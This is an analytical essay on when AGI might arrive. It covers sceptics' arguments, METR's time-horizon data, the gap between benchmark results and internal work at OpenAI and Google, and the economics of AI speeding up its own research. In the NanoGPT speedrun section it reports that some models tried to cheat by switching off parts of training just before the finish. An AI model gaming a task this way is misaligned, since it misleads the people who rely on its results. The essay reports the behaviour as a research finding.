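When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet expected a leading model to master it in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. Six months later he wrote, in a post quoted in the same Hacker News discussion, that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected. Pixel Magazine reports that he also moved his AGI forecast earlier. He had already cut it from about ten years to about five during 2025.

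He still doubts that training on more text is enough. In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Astra's abilities don't show whether he was right, since OpenAI credits them to reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But his claim matters less for when AGI might arrive if companies can keep combining pretraining with other methods that work.

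His foundation does not call Astra AGI. The foundation's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real problems. It had said at the launch that mastering them would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterward.

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be supplemented with symbols, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in algebra or software. He says a network learns what usually goes together in its training examples and fails on problems too unlike them. In a 2022 debate over scaling, he argued that GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mainly because it was trained on more text, and that both lacked a model of the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes and disputes this argument. In 2025, Marcus's *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* gave new examples, such as GPT-5 struggling to follow the rules of chess.

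Marcus's best evidence is a kind of failure that gets worse as problems grow. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another without ever placing a larger ring on a smaller one. People who master it can, in principle, handle any number of rings. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports that researchers at Tufts University found that AI models for controlling robots could solve the puzzle with a few rings but failed with more. A hybrid system, in which a network recognised the scene and a symbolic program did the planning, generalised better.

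Failure on large stacks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle can come from occasional errors, even in a system that understands the rule. A stack of *n* rings takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three rings take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. A player who makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve three rings 99% of the time but ten rings only 36% of the time. A language model that is allowed to write software can avoid this problem by writing a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of rings.

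Marcus called GPT-6 Astra a genuine advance and said it vindicated him, according to a quotation that the user gleem posted in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. He had a point, because Astra wrote down the objects, positions and rules of each game in a compact algebra of its own while playing. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote a small program to solve a maze and then added others to handle guards and moving patrols.

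But this vindication weakens his case for a late date. Astra, a language model that OpenAI trained, invented the notation while playing. If explicit symbolic models were what present methods lacked, those methods have apparently begun to produce them. Still, Astra's skill at games is little evidence of progress in original theories, new forms of art or robotics, which were his reasons for expecting no AGI this decade.

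### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, thinks that text is the wrong material. He compares the data a language model receives with what a small child sees. The optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. That makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes,

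roughly as much as all the text that goes into one of the largest language models.

One objection is that most of what a child sees is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. LeCun replies that a system can learn from this repetition because it makes the next moment partly predictable. He wants to train models to predict the consequences of actions using a simplified description of the world that omits details such as the exact movement of every leaf.

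His group at Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. They trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control a robot arm in laboratories absent from its training data, where it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. This was a good result for so little robot data, but a robot in a household or factory would need to make far fewer mistakes.

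LeCun's predictions about language models have been less accurate. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves a phone lying on it, because no text explains this. By 2023, language models answered such questions correctly. Evidently text contains more information about the physical world than he thought.

LeCun's argument is stronger when it concerns acting in the physical world. Describing how to carry a full cup across a room is much easier than doing it, and robots are still clumsy at such chores. Astra's success with ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of physical skill, because objects in those games move exactly as the rules dictate and never slip or break. In 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That fits a forecast in the 2040s if AGI includes housework and plumbing, but his argument is much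 weaker for desk work.

### What a long attempt teaches

Another possible obstacle is that reinforcement learning gives a model little feedback. A model may work on a problem for hours and then be graded only on whether it succeeded. Karpathy compared this to sucking supervision through a straw, because training uses that single result to judge thousands of steps. If the final answer is correct, any wrong turns along the way are rewarded too.

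The amount of information can be calculated. When a model in pretraining gives the correct next token a chance of one in eight, seeing that token provides 3 bits of information. An attempt that ends in success with probability *p* provides on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is at most 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. At a 1% success rate it is only 0.08 bits, since the result is nearly always the same. If the attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in the pretraining example. At a million tokens it gets another hundred times less.

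On this view, training will become very expensive as tasks get longer. That could be a serious problem for work such as running a company, where one attempt may last a year and nobody can run thousands of attempts in parallel under the same conditions.

But a few bits can improve a model a great deal. After pretraining, a model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and reinforcement learning mainly has to make it use that knowledge well. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines, found that adjusting a tiny fraction of a model's numbers gave the full benefit of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This fits the calculation, because so little information can be stored in relatively few numbers.

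The mathematics results of 2026 are further evidence that the obstacle is less serious than it looks, at least where a computer can check the answer. Developers can also score individual steps, or start with short tasks and lengthen them so that the success rate stays near one half. None of these methods helps much when people disagree about whether the work was good. Low information per attempt is therefore a better reason to expect progress to vary between kinds of work than to expect it to be slow everywhere.

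### Whether passing a test shows the ability

People who expect AGI soon reply to all these arguments that sceptics have repeatedly named something language models could not do, and that larger models, longer reasoning or better software then made it possible. AI systems mastered each version of ARC-AGI in less time than the one before. This record gives good reason to expect the remaining gaps to close as well.

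Sceptics answer that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argued in advance that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI would not show that a system is AGI. The essay compares using a poor test of intelligence to measuring happiness by how many times a day people smile.

The results for Astra give this answer some support. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's on the same harness, but at launch the two models tied on a broad index by Artificial Analysis, according to Pixel Magazine. Astra also lost about 80 points on a test of professional work that uses a chess-style rating system. A model rated 80 points below another should lose about 61% of their direct comparisons. A general ability to master unfamiliar tasks would probably have raised Astra's scores on most tests. However, Astra ranked clearly first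 on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests.

Sceptics can also protect their position by changing their criteria for AGI. The consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It says he helped to write a definition of AGI but now relies on ten requirements from a bet, some of which sound more like superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, though Marcus had endorsed Hassabis's very demanding definition months before Astra appeared.

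The optimists' track record has a weakness too, because it comes mostly from abilities that are easy to test automatically. No such test exists for learning on the job over a year, so that ability could remain a problem even as AI passes more tests. The record is strong evidence that AI will soon do well at almost anything with a clear score, but only moderate evidence about other abilities.

### From a missing idea to a date

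To turn a missing ability into a date, a forecaster has to guess how many new ideas AGI needs and how long each will take to find. As an illustration, suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, six years apart on average, and that AGI needs *k* more of them. The chance that all of them arrive within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/6) × [1 + *t*/6 + … + (*t*/6)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!].

| Breakthroughs needed | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
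|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| 3 | 7 | 16 | 32 |

Counting from late 2026, the median arrival date for AGI is about 2031 if it needs one breakthrough and near the end of 2042 if it needs three. Someone could therefore forecast AGI in the 2040s because they think three problems of ordinary difficulty remain, even if they don't expect any single problem to take decades.

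The inputs are little better than guesses. Six years is roughly the average gap between the success of deep learning in image recognition in 2012, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, and reasoning models in 2024. But many researchers would also count GPT-3 in 2020 and the use of human feedback to train chatbots in 2022. Including those cuts the average gap to three years and moves the median date for three more breakthroughs to 2034. With an average gap of ten years, the median would be about 2053.

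The table is based on researchers finding one idea after another. If separate teams work on three problems at the same time, and each problem takes six years on average, the median wait for all three is only 9.5 years, which gives 2036. This estimate is probably closer to the truth, because companies are working on memory, robots and reinforcement learning in parallel. But a new idea may need years of development before it works at scale. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, although reasoning models spread through the industry in a few months.

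The number of breakthroughs needed is the least certain input. Patel stresses one gap, while Karpathy listed several and still estimated a decade. A forecaster who gives equal chances to one, two and three breakthroughs, found one after another, gets a median of about 2036. To get a median in the 2040s, they have to be fairly confident that several separate ideas are missing and that finding one won't help much with the others. Learning on the job is still a good candidate for such an idea, and so is skilled physical work if the definition of AGI includes it. Solving unfamiliar puzzles was also a good candidate until September 2026.

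## Test results compared with real work

Researchers can measure how much work AI already does unaided, though not how many ideas AI research still needs. The organisation METR measures this by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and its results provide the strongest trend-based argument for AGI within a few years. Figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 support a later date, because the tasks AI could do reliably in their own staff's work were far shorter than in METR's tests.

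### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a person. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR first has people with relevant experience attempt each task. It pays them extra for speed or success and stops them after eight hours, according to a review of the research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

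*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is its horizon, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The method works because the time experts need for a task predicts well whether a model will succeed at it. METR's research summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explains that agents often have the skill for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

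Most of the figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The GPT-2 figure comes from the review, and the Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
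| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours |

That is nearly 15 doublings in about seven years, or one every six months. METR's first estimate was seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four months.

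A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from a horizon of 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI reaches a one-month horizon in spring 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the dates are early 2028 and spring 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, says they suggest a median of three years to AGI, even though it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

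A constant error in the measured task lengths would weaken this argument only slightly. If METR's tests exaggerate the length of task that AI can do in practice by a factor of ten, correcting for that delays each date by only 13 months, assuming the length doubles every four months. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s needs a reason to think that the growth itself will slow, or that it doesn't carry over to other work.

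### Weaknesses of the tests

The most recent points on METR's chart are very uncertain. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which covers about 15 months of progress at the four-month doubling rate. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability. METR had expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January. This raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which is still a small number for measuring a horizon of 16 hours.

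METR's human completion times may be too short or too long. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that half the people fail can look shorter than it is. The times can also be too long, because a skilled programmer who has never seen a piece of software will take much longer to work on it than the person who maintains it. Witkin also complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people.

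In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and points out that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours and the same curve holds at higher success rates, a rough guess is that its horizon is 29 minutes at 95% and 4 minutes at 99%. Those are very short times to be able to trust a worker. But if the curve kept its shape while the horizon doubled every four months, the 99% horizon would take only about two and a half years longer than the 50% horizon to reach 16 hours.

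The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for forecasting AGI. METR needs tasks that a program can score, which excludes most tasks that depend on judgment. Witkin quotes METR's list of other differences from real work: the tasks don't involve other agents, they rarely require conserving a limited resource, and very few penalize a mistake. Lee adds that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that people can disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

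Progress may also be fastest on the kind of task that METR uses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and have deliberately trained their models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic's recent nearly twofold speed-up was measured on an index of easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain.

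Even in programming, work that passes automatic tests may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and would have rejected roughly half of them. If maintainers reject half of the passing work however long the task is, even an agent that passes every test can't reach 80% acceptance on tasks of any length. However, METR notes that the agents had no chance to respond to human feedback, as a programmer normally would.

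### Research that needs judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker on tasks that required judgment.

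In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, which is METR's own line of work. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results are good evidence of a current weakness, but they would support a late date for AGI much more strongly if METR had given the same tasks to several generations of models and found little improvement.

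Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result.

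Two projects are a tiny sample, reviewers at such conferences also reject most papers written by people, and stronger models have come out since. But a research paper usually takes people months, and the agents completed the engineering without producing an acceptable paper, so the project's length doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

METR has also proposed the "expenditure horizon", a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. It is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The budget includes people's time, running the AI and the computing for experiments.

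METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that cutting it by a further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, and that most of those hours went into ideas that failed. It then had AI models work alone to improve on the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

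The models' expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Some models tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable, but described most of them as adjusting settings.

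At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a person's time, while people had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest. The result fits the view that AI is cheap and good at small improvements and falls behind on larger ones. But METR didn't test any models released from summer 2026 onwards, and it measured AI working alone, whereas researchers normally choose which parts of a job to give it.

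### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Figures from ordinary work avoid some of these problems because employees set the tasks for their own purposes. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam used such figures to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI number is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI used.

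Naam compared these lengths with the ones benchmark scores would predict. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point increase on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). This rule gives a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one found there, and just over six hours for Google, 41 times as long. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100, although its authors had warned that AI might do worse on real tasks than on benchmark tasks.

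Unlike Google's figure, which covers a single period, OpenAI's can show a trend. The company's first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), came out on 6 September, when it also announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. The human direction matters because over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

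The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a task on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
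| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The second and fourth rows come from a Russian account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

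### How much of the gap is real

Part of Naam's gap comes from whose working time is counted. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people like its own researchers, who are specialists working on their own systems, 16 minutes could be as much as 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. The remaining gaps would then be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

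His benchmark figures are also estimates, because they use the ECI to extend METR's scale to newer models. The 80% horizon that METR measured, 3 hours 6 minutes, is only 12 times as long as the one at OpenAI. That ratio somewhat understates the gap, since OpenAI's October models were probably better than the model METR had measured in spring.

Employees also choose which tasks to give to AI, which could distort the results in either direction. They may do the tasks they expect it to fail at themselves, which would make its success rate look too high. They may also give it harder tasks as it improves, so its success rate on 15-minute tasks, for example, could stay the same for months even though it was getting better. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff may have changed what they delegate.

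A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, it would delay the forecast by about 20 months, which is nowhere near enough to reach the 2040s. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two ranges of task length, and treating each as a task of about 2.8 or 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

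| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this estimate, Naam is right about the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon in the same work has been growing almost as fast as METR's. Agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable at short ones.

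The variation between kinds of work could explain this. Suppose AI always failed at certain kinds of task, and these made up a fifth of the total. Its overall success rate could then never exceed 80%, so its 80% horizon would stay close to zero even if it could complete much longer tasks of other kinds. When developers fixed one of the weaknesses, the horizon might jump from minutes to hours. A slow rise in the 80% horizon may therefore be a poor guide to how fast it will rise later.

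The 80% row is also fragile, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and its doubling time would be about six months. Naam had OpenAI's monthly figures and did not need this shortcut. But his comparison covers only four months, in which METR's trend predicts one doubling, and a change in the tasks that staff delegated could hide most of that increase.

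### From 16 minutes to a month of work

A forecast can start from Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Reaching a month of work requires 9.3 doublings, and reaching a year requires 12.9. The dates depend almost entirely on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | 80% success on a month of work | 80% success on a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Late 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 1 year | 2036 | 2039 |
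| 19 months | 2041 | 2047 |
| 2 years | 2045 | 2052 |

A forecaster who takes month-long tasks as the sign of AGI has to assume a doubling time of about 17 months or longer to get a date in the 2040s. The only support for such a slow rate is the 80% horizon at OpenAI over a few months of 2026. If the 50% horizon from the same figures keeps doubling every five months, it would reach a month of work by mid-2029.

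However, an AI that can complete a month of AI research isn't necessarily AGI. METR and OpenAI mostly measured software and research, where results are easier to check. AI may be further behind in teaching, management and law, and may improve more slowly there, but nobody has published a comparable series for those fields. The weak results on judgment are a better reason to expect a long delay in those jobs than the 16-minute figure, which is hard to defend as the only basis for a late AGI date.

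The work OpenAI measured is also the work of making better AI. If agents come to do most of it, the doubling times of 2026 may not predict later ones well.

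## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Most forecasts of AGI in the 2040s assume that people will keep doing most of the research. If AI could replace them, a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire people, and decades of remaining work might take a few years. At ten times the present pace, eighteen years of progress would take less than two. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree more about whether AI could speed up research this way than about anything else.

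Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a software-only singularity. As Erdil summarises the argument, AI will become better than people at coding and research well before it can do every remote job, and will then start improving its own software. Better software makes each AI researcher more capable and lets the same chips run more of them, so the next improvement comes sooner. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures model, with eight adjustable numbers, in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. That is years later than in the *AI 2027* scenario but well before the 2040s.

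### Returns to research

Whether progress would really keep speeding up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. When *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. Let *R* be research effort. A simple version of the model is

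growth rate of *A* = *R* × *A*^(−1/*r*).

Growth slows as *A* rises because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The return to research, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when growth is steady.

As long as people do the research, growth continues only if companies keep adding researchers and equipment. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

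AI could change this because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI did all the research and needed only chips, research effort would rise in proportion to efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table uses an assumed six months for the first doubling.

| Return to research (*r*) | Each doubling takes | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient |
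|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 15.5 years | 511 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.9 years | 27 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 21% less time | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 29% less time | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

Growth speeds up if the return, *r*, is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Even slowing growth can bring a lot of progress at first, since an *r* of 0.7 still gives a 32-fold gain in about five years.

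Cunningham and colleagues estimate *r* by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Efficiency, the number of researchers and the chips available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. This puts *r* at almost exactly 1, the threshold in the simple model between progress accelerating explosively and fizzling out, so a small error in either growth rate would change which outcome the model predicts.

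### Experiments as a second input

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its models. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

Suppose half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

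The result is very different if thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose each 1% increase in thinking raises research effort by half a percent, however much thinking there already is. A thousandfold increase in thinking would then raise research effort 32-fold with no extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to try to find out which case is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A very good researcher learns more from each experiment than a mediocre one, and can often test an idea on a small model first. With more efficient software, an experiment of a given size also needs less computing power. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, these savings may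 disappear.

AI may also help with only some parts of training a model. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls only by about half, and further improvements to the same process save almost nothing. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows again.

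### Erdil's three objections

In April 2025, Erdil gave three reasons for doubting a software-only singularity. The first is that an AI researcher's job is much messier than writing code and reasoning about results, so he doesn't expect AI to automate research much earlier than other remote work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* partly supports him. Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. Those gaps may be narrowing. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project is worth a year of work,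 so the comparison addresses only part of the objection.

His second objection is that software research needs data and computing power for experiments as well as thought. If thinking became thousands of times more plentiful while data and computing power stayed much the same, he expects that shortages of these would stop the singularity.

The third is that many of the most important software advances seem to work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that gives this some support. It found that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. But by their own figures, better algorithms made matching GPT-2 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so plenty of advances evidently do work on small models.

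Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong". If they were all wrong, he thought a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not. Overall, he gave a roughly 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in algorithms would become ten times as fast for at least a few months in a row while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. Together, these estimates imply about a 20% chance that his arguments are all wrong.

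The event he described is so extreme that a fourfold speed-up lasting five years, which would fit twenty years of algorithmic progress into five, wouldn't count. He has also become less confident since then. If he meant the same event in November 2026, when he gave it a 10–20% chance over only three years, his estimate has risen considerably.

Erdil expects a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy rather than through AI research alone. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, his colleague Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as engines. Erdil expects this loop to start too late to bring AGI much closer.

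### How strong the loop is now

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because people use it for different things. Anthropic uses it for AI that designs its own successor without human help, and says it has not reached that point. Others use it for any case of AI helping to improve AI, which has been happening for years. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase in their model and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because ideas could become harder to find faster than AI improves.

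Their condition multiplies three quantities:

strength of the loop = (return to research) × (rise in research effort per point of ability) × (rise in ability from more efficient software).

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. On the ECI, Epoch AI's index of model ability, a model is estimated to gain about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. With a return to research of 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

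The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and different figures can easily give a different answer. The first row below uses their figures, and each other row changes one of them.

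| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Their figures | 0.56 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human labour, a third of the cost of research | 0.2 |
| The whole gain came during the last eight of the 16 points | 1.1 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

These changes are all plausible. One estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. Coding agents improved a great deal later in the period, and the tenfold growth rate comes from a 2026 estimate that counts improvements to every stage of development. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, and even weaker evidence that it will remain unable to.

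A loop below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. At 0.56, an improvement that people make leads to a further improvement 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on, for a total of 2.3 times the original. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a similar quantity a "reproduction number", like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and it can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would therefore not prove that a software-only singularity had begun.

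In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that an acceleration might fizzle for several reasons, but that the evidence for none of them is overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters had thought a big acceleration unlikely in August 2025, when the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

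### The companies' own measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude played at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work, but no area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

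Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd extended this trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. However, two dates six months apart are weak evidence of a trend. Companies probably hand over the easiest work first, and the last tasks they hand over may be the decisions that people have most trouble writing instructions for. If those decisions take up a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't speed them up, the whole process can't become more than ten times as fast.

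Other measures suggest a large effect but are hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's productivity, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may be too generous, since Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a much smaller rise in finished software than in coding activity.

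Researchers' own estimates may be too high. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said that AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. METR saw reasons to doubt even those numbers. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of its staff to assess the risk from automated research. It said that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that research could accelerate a lot before AI fully automated it.

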